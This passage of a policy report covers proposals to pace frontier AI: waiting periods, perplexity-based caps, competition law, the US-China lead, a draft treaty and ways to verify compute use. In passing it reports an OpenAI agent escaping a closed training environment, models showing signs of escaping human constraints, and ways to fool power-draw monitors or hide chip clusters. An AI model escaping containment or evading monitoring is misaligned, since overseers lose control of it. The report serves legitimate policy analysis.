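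The right to publish without a veto answers part of this objection, because an evaluator can embarrass a company even without the power to fine it. But Anthropic granted the access and could end it, and it would have the most reason to do so when the evaluators found something serious. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would remove that choice.

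### A speed limit on self-improvement

Under Amodei's most unusual proposal, a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During those 14 days, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable.

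A fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. It also sets an upper limit on the number of generations in a year, even if training took no time at all:

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Extra time if a generation takes six months | Extra time if a generation takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8% | 47% |
| 60 days | 6 | 33% | 200% |
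| 90 days | 4 | 49% | 300% |

The measure therefore burdens companies little today and would restrain them most during the runaway acceleration they say they fear. That makes it easier to adopt than a pause. Even with a 14-day wait, AI systems could go through 26 generations in a year, more than anyone could study carefully.

The table assumes that development stops during the wait, but it could continue. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, which may be nearly as useful. A company could also make many small improvements, none "significant" enough to trigger a wait. And the exception for safety work is hard to police, because making a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it a better researcher too. An evaluator who could see what staff were asking the model to do might catch some of this.

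### Caps on capability

Amodei's proposed law would also set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as public release. This goes further than the usual safety test before a product launch, which might let a company use a dangerous model privately for months.

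Any cap requires a way to measure capability. Pachocki's answer is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A model reads text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(fragment *i*, given all the text before it)

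A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 100 percent would score 0. In the usual natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent. OpenAI's scores come from predicting computer code that it kept out of training, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Pachocki links these scores to events:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right fragment | What it corresponds to |
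|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Under his proposal, companies would agree on a score and not exceed it until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Then they would agree on the next score.

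They would not have long to settle the first one. METR calculated from OpenAI's data for 2026 that the figure was falling by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the rate before 2026.

Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. Developers can often forecast it before they finish training, so they could stop before crossing the limit. Pachocki adds that perplexity works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. A limit on compute would miss improvements in algorithms, which let a company build a better model with the same chips. For this reason, the commentator Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, though perhaps still not the right measure.

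Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of problems. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A perplexity cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

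Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a cap would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous without slowing it much.

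Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 40 percent. A model that treats the word as a single fragment has a loss of 0.92, while one that splits it in two has an average loss per fragment of 0.46, though it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of fragments would fix this. The companies would still have to use the same test text, and any company that trained on that text would get a misleadingly good score.

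Pachocki proposed using "other measurements" alongside perplexity. Kaplan wants these to include a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A cap based on all four measurements would be harder to cheat. But the last two have no agreed unit, so a company could always dispute whether it had reached the limit.

### Competition law and investors

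Companies that agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising not to conspire in this way. AI companies would be slowing a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but their agreement would take a similar form.

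Amodei accepts that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. They are partly talking about different things. A company can delay its own model, invite evaluators or publish a score without asking anyone. It takes a greater legal risk if it promises a rival that it will stop at a certain capability if the rival does too. Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which reduces the legal risk but gives each company less assurance about what the others will do. If a statute set the limits, the companies would not need to agree with one another.

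Investors were less of an obstacle to slowing down in 2026 than the sums at stake would suggest. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic did sell shares, and Karpf takes this as a sign that Amodei's commercial ambitions come before his fears. Yet Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, on the day the company announced its delays. One morning's trading doesn't show whether the delays or other news caused the rise. Investors may also have judged that six weeks would cost little or that an accident would cost more. A year's delay would test their support more than six weeks did.

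### Who should go first?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the talk of pacing was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules the companies had shaped for their own benefit.

The challenge is fair to companies that say the danger is near and that they can still choose. But in the first version of Grace's game, a company that accepts it loses, and the race goes on without its most cautious player. In the second version, going first may persuade the others to follow. Anthropic's two waiting periods give a rough idea of how it sees its position. It will wait 14 days on its own, and says it would wait 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to do the same.

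Amodei also expects competition for recruits to push other companies to follow. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for a company in the lead. Such pressure doesn't require an agreement, so it raises no problem with competition law.

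Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic can influence others in this way only if it also races toward superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best safety practices in the industry are, in his view, far from adequate. The method also seems better suited to spreading practices like evaluation programs than long delays. A rival can copy an evaluation program and keep selling its models as before, but it would lose customers if it copied a long delay, and the delay would attract few recruits.

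Karpf objects to companies setting the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that each part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way. Many of the proposed rules would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer regulators to set the terms, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

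Amodei concedes some of this in his November essay. He now asks for testers with the legal power to block training and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to ask for either. But Karpf's point about revision still applies to everything Anthropic has done voluntarily, since Amodei calls those steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

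### What companies have stopped or delayed

The companies have taken some real steps, most of them short or limited to particular models. Kahn, Constantin, Parekh and Berkowitz report the following:

| Company | Stopped, delayed or restricted | Promised, proposed or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face attack; training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a closed training environment; its public share sale | Common limits on capability, with no first limit named |
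| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January; use of new frontier models in capability research, for 14 days; general release of new frontier models, until its filters against misuse improve | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days; mandatory testing and evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | No delay announced with Hassabis's September reply | Support for the direction of Amodei's plan |
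| SpaceXAI | No delay announced with Musk's September reply | Support for Amodei's plan |

OpenAI's pauses were responses to accidents, and Altman and Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost." A pause on one model may do little to slow a company as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, training on other models made up for most of the lost activity.

Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no incident forced it. The company says it will use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment (how well they follow human intentions). It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior researchers. In Grace's example of shared safety research, moving people to safety work is worthwhile even if a rival keeps racing, provided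 the rival uses what Anthropic learns.

Six weeks is a substantial delay because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's models were improving as fast as METR calculated for OpenAI's, six weeks of progress would improve log-perplexity by about 0.018. Before 2026, OpenAI took around ten months to improve that much. But researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed, so the model that starts training in January may be better than the one that would have started in November.

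### Congress after the midterms

A law could bind companies that have made no promises, and it would remove most of the difficulty with competition law. The White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). That would make audits and board oversight compulsory, but audits can make companies more careful without slowing them down.

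Before the midterm elections in November, legislators urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Amodei and ban the most advanced AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). President Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. A pacing law would therefore need his consent or substantial Republican support.

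Amodei's five principles are still an outline, and the main dispute over any federal law may be how much it would restrict the states. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without passing any federal rules in its place. Amodei opposed that attempt and wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but would accept uniform national rules on matters such as deepfakes. California already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If Trump and the new Congress can't agree, only state legislatures will be able to make voluntary delays mandatory. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now.

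## Would the United States and China both hold back?

An American law that slowed every company in the country would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Amodei therefore argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Amodei expects the Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

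Under this rule, a nine-month lead allows nine months of delay in total. Once American companies have used those months, they can slow further only if Chinese developers slow too. The last step of Amodei's September plan was therefore coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible." In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its chip export controls.

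### How far ahead is the United States?

Dan Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

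Other estimates compare the best publicly available models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese. In October 2026, Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December, Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

These differences matter a great deal for Amodei's rule. A six-month delay would leave American companies three months ahead if Wang's highest figure is right, but three months behind if Raschka's is. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the true lead could be longer once the leading companies' unreleased models are counted.

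Bauschard doubts that a single number can describe the lead. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the important question is whether one side can do something new to the other, such as carry out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or repair.

The US lead in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Wang's figure is about 7 to 1, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1. The gap between the largest single sites may be wider. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

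Counts of chips inside China leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The lead in compute also depends on how soon China can make its own chips in large numbers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests this will happen in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its sanctions as poorly as it has so far, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment and components.

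Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines several possible reasons companies with so much less compute are only months behind, including better algorithms such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An efficient algorithm narrows the gap only if the company with less compute benefits more from it. If both sides adopt it and benefit equally, a company with ten times the compute keeps its full advantage.

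Copying helps the follower more, because the leader has nobody ahead to copy. A Chinese company can train its model on the outputs of an American one (distillation) or steal the model itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a slowdown would shrink the American lead more gradually than Amodei's rule implies.

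### Can extra compute pay for a slowdown?

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, argues that the United States can accept pacing because its real advantage is several years' lead in compute, not a few months' lead in research. Under the pacing he has in mind, companies would limit how much compute they use to develop better models but continue to sell and use the models they have.

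The argument depends on how well compute converts into research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because research is hard to divide up. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a thousand AI researchers will duplicate more work than ten. His figures fit a simple rule:

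research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^*λ*

Solving 1.9 = 3.5^*λ* gives *λ* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. The same rule shows what an American company could give up:

| Research compute compared with the Chinese rival's | Share of the American company's full amount | Research speed compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
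| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | The same |

The company could move 43 percent of its research compute to safety and security and still advance 1.4 times as fast as its rival, or move 71 percent and keep pace. But these results are sensitive to *λ*. If *λ* were 0.3, the company would advance only about 1.5 times as fast as its rival, even with its full compute advantage.

Parrack adds that pacing may slow development less than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful development might have avoided some of these delays. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from spies. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation.

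Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. The gap would be wider if both countries spent the same amount of compute on research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spent half a unit on research, it would have half a unit left to run AI systems. If one American company matched that research, the United States would have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much as China. If four American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14.

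Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remain divided. If five American companies equally shared nine units of compute to China's one, each would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project and would work about 1.3 times as fast. If nine companies shared them, none would have an advantage over the Chinese project. The US government could let American companies pool their compute too, but it would have to deal with the competition law that already makes joint restraint risky.

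Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If smuggled or Chinese-made chips tripled the Chinese company's compute while the American company's stayed the same, the American company's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.1. Parrack's version of pacing offers some protection because it limits research rather than the construction of data centers. American compute could keep growing, and companies could use it if they had to speed up again.

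The United States might also misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. With research 1.9 times as fast as its rival's, an American company could recover a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 depends on both sides having equally capable AI to help with the research. If a better Chinese model gave its developers an advantage like the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's small experiment, that would cancel nearly all the benefit of the extra American compute.

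If American companies had been doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones for the past year, the Chinese lag should have grown from about six months to nearly twelve, but Wang still puts it at six to nine. Perhaps compute has only recently become so useful for research, as Parrack's argument about increasingly capable AI would suggest. Or perhaps Chinese companies make up much of the difference by copying. In that case American compute protects the lead less well than he thinks, but an American slowdown would also hold China back more.

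*America First* asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI without China, since the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it. If Parrack's numbers are right, it could, up to a point. A company working 1.9 times as fast as its rival could slow by almost half before its lead began to shrink. Slowing further would reduce the lead, so American restraint would not be enough if China's own rate of progress became dangerous.

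### A draft treaty

The most complete plan for stopping both countries is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. They wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, and they thought that might take decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Other powerful states could join later, but the council would stay small so it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to accept the restrictions. They estimate that a deal between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would fail within a couple of years because the next closest developer would catch up.

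The agreement would limit training according to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

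Governments would also find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore do modest work in private but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

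Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after one year a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had required 3 × 10^24, almost as much as DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to check. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

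Scher and colleagues think a worried coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a project heading toward superintelligence.

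They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, since they do not expect governments to adopt it all at once. They admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, impose losses on industry and investors, and open some routes to authoritarian control. The United States would also give up its lead, which Amodei's rule is meant to protect.

In 2025 they believed the design was technically sufficient but lacked political support. They warned that delay would make it harder to enforce, because chips would spread and AI systems might begin to improve one another quickly. On the second point, at least, the situation has worsened since then.

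### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By late September, their officials had held a first dialogue on AI as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Trump was no more enthusiastic about slowing down, and that week he wrote a series of posts about winning the race, which Leavy (2026) praised in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

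Xi's state visit at the end of September still produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

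An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. It is hard to judge how well this would work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

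On November 10, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two countries had held technical talks about AI safeguards. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him as calling the talks "still a work in progress," with nothing to announce. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

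The leaders then met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. At the wider summit there, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the leaders' meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement but named no specific guardrail.

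Bessent announced one concrete result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Neither country has to build less capable AI to keep this promise, and Bessent did not say how either would check that the other was keeping it.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was a separate meeting or consisted only of Rubio's technical talks and the hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on January 10. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions and political changes in Washington could test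 that truce.

### Why China suspects a slowdown

Beijing has an obvious reason to see Amodei's rule as flawed. American companies would slow down only while they stayed ahead, and the US government would keep the best chips away from their Chinese rivals. The slowdown could make AI safer for everyone, but it would also leave China behind for as long as it lasted. This objection fits Stan's description of Beijing's view of the plan as "a Cold War script."

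American officials have given China further reason for distrust. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a license.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) concludes that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Export controls are an obvious tool for this, but they only help in a negotiation if the United States is willing to lift them. Amodei wants to keep the controls whatever China agrees to, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

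Anthropic takes almost the opposite view of the lead, arguing that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in compute. China might then negotiate because it could not expect to win a race. The events of November support this argument only weakly. Xi met Trump at the Shenzhen summit even though the United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, but the meeting produced no limit on AI development.

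Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could also frighten China into acting while it still can. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, a slowdown that preserved the lead would provoke China less than a sprint to extend it, but more than a treaty that set the same limits for both countries.

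### Could they still reach an agreement?

Scher and colleagues make the most ambitious case that the United States and China could both hold back. If superintelligence might kill everyone, the two governments are like the players in Grace's second game, and each has a selfish reason to stop once it is sure that the other will. Leaders might also support a halt because of other dangers, such as mass unemployment or new weapons.

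There is some evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had already called for shared rules and technical standards.

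An essay does not commit a government to anything. China would also give up little under Xi's proposals while it is behind, because rules that hold back the leading country benefit the one in second place. But if Chinese leaders believe what *Qiushi* published, they already think AI is dangerous, and the United States would only have to persuade them that it would keep its side of a bargain.

Others think the two countries are more likely to agree to hold back if they proceed gradually. Lifland and colleagues think it may be wise to begin with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify restraint. Neither approach requires China to accept a limit now. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage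 is large enough to allow reasonable precautions in the meantime, and supports three bills in Congress that Amodei has endorsed as ways to restrain China.

Trump, whose consent matters most on the American side, is among the opponents of an agreement. He has rejected global rules and wants to stay ahead. Leavy shares his view that slowing down would help China. Rubio is more cautious than hostile, but he expects each government to pursue its national interest. These positions make sense if the main danger of AI is that the other country will have more of it, as in Grace's first game.

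Diplomacy also moves more slowly than AI. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) observes that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with it. Two months after Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, officials had still not explained publicly how it would work. In less than five months, the perplexity of OpenAI's models could reach the next level that worries Pachocki.

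The most likely agreements for now are therefore those that don't affect the American lead, such as warnings about accidents, shared testing methods and human control of weapons. They could build the habits and trust that a stricter deal would need. A limit on development would require either China to accept a lasting disadvantage or the United States to let its lead shrink.

Any such bargain would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades.

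## Could anyone check that restricted research had stopped?

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's claim that it had stopped banned AI research, so an agreement between them would need verification, a way for each to check that the other is complying. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries on risks that cross borders. A purely American law would need verification too, since companies can also cheat. How well verification works depends on what the rules forbid.

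### Why research is harder to see than training

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s draw about 10 megawatts and cost more than $300 million at the 2025 price. A building that holds that many chips needs an unusual amount of cooling.

Research can begin with far less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute developers needed to work out each one. A rule limiting every group to eight H100s could still have allowed half of these improvements. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 and draw about as much power as a home electric-car charger. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably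 find every cluster of that size in the world.

Barnett's count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale, so a transformative method can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Conversely, Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones. A hidden team could therefore have plenty of ideas but would need more chips to find out which ones work at large scale, and a larger number of chips is easier to detect.

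### Checking chips and data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the ways to check how countries use AI chips. They assumed that the cheat would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret project. They estimated how long the main methods would take to prepare:

| Method | What it could establish | Time needed, as of November 2024 |
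|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Who claims to own which chips, and where | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Checks at the entrances of data centers | Whether chips leave or enter | Under 2 years |
| Satellite images | Where large data centers may be | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one large model together | Under 1 year |
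| Timed signals to each chip | Roughly where the chip is | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors beside or inside chips | What the chips are doing | 2–5 years |

The methods that could be ready soonest need little new technology, but inspectors would have to enter foreign data centers, compare the chips with the registry and install cameras. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. More advanced methods would let a country reveal less about its work, but they are still immature. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring inside chips and expected it to take another two to five years. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), Perrigo found only a small group of engineers working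 on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the search for undeclared sites fails as the sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Electricity records have the same limitation, because a hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, which is hard to tell apart from the demand of millions of mid-sized businesses.

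Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

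Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are doing. The most practical method for now is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers, while chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. An operator could divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could not easily train a large model together. Nobody would have to read the operator's code, but the limits might also block permitted work with images or video.

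Re-running parts of the training gives better evidence but requires more trust. The operator would record the data and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then repeat a few short segments to see whether each one produced the next saved copy. They would have to do this in a computing facility that both governments trusted not to leak the model, and none exists.

Measuring electricity would be less intrusive. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that the classifier had not been trained on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows how an operator could make such a classifier mislabel work. Its three classification rules labeled five kinds of non-training work as training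 at least 97 percent of the time. Two of the rules recognized one type of training only 59 and 47 percent of the time. A power reading could give inspectors a reason to visit, but it could not prove what a chip had done.

Operators could combine these methods to show that they had too little unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and its operator can account for 95 percent of their working time. The remaining 5 percent equals 500 chips running full time. That may be too few to train a frontier model, but eight chips would have been enough for half of Barnett's improvements. A check that works well for large training runs can therefore miss a great deal of research.

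### When training no longer needs one big site

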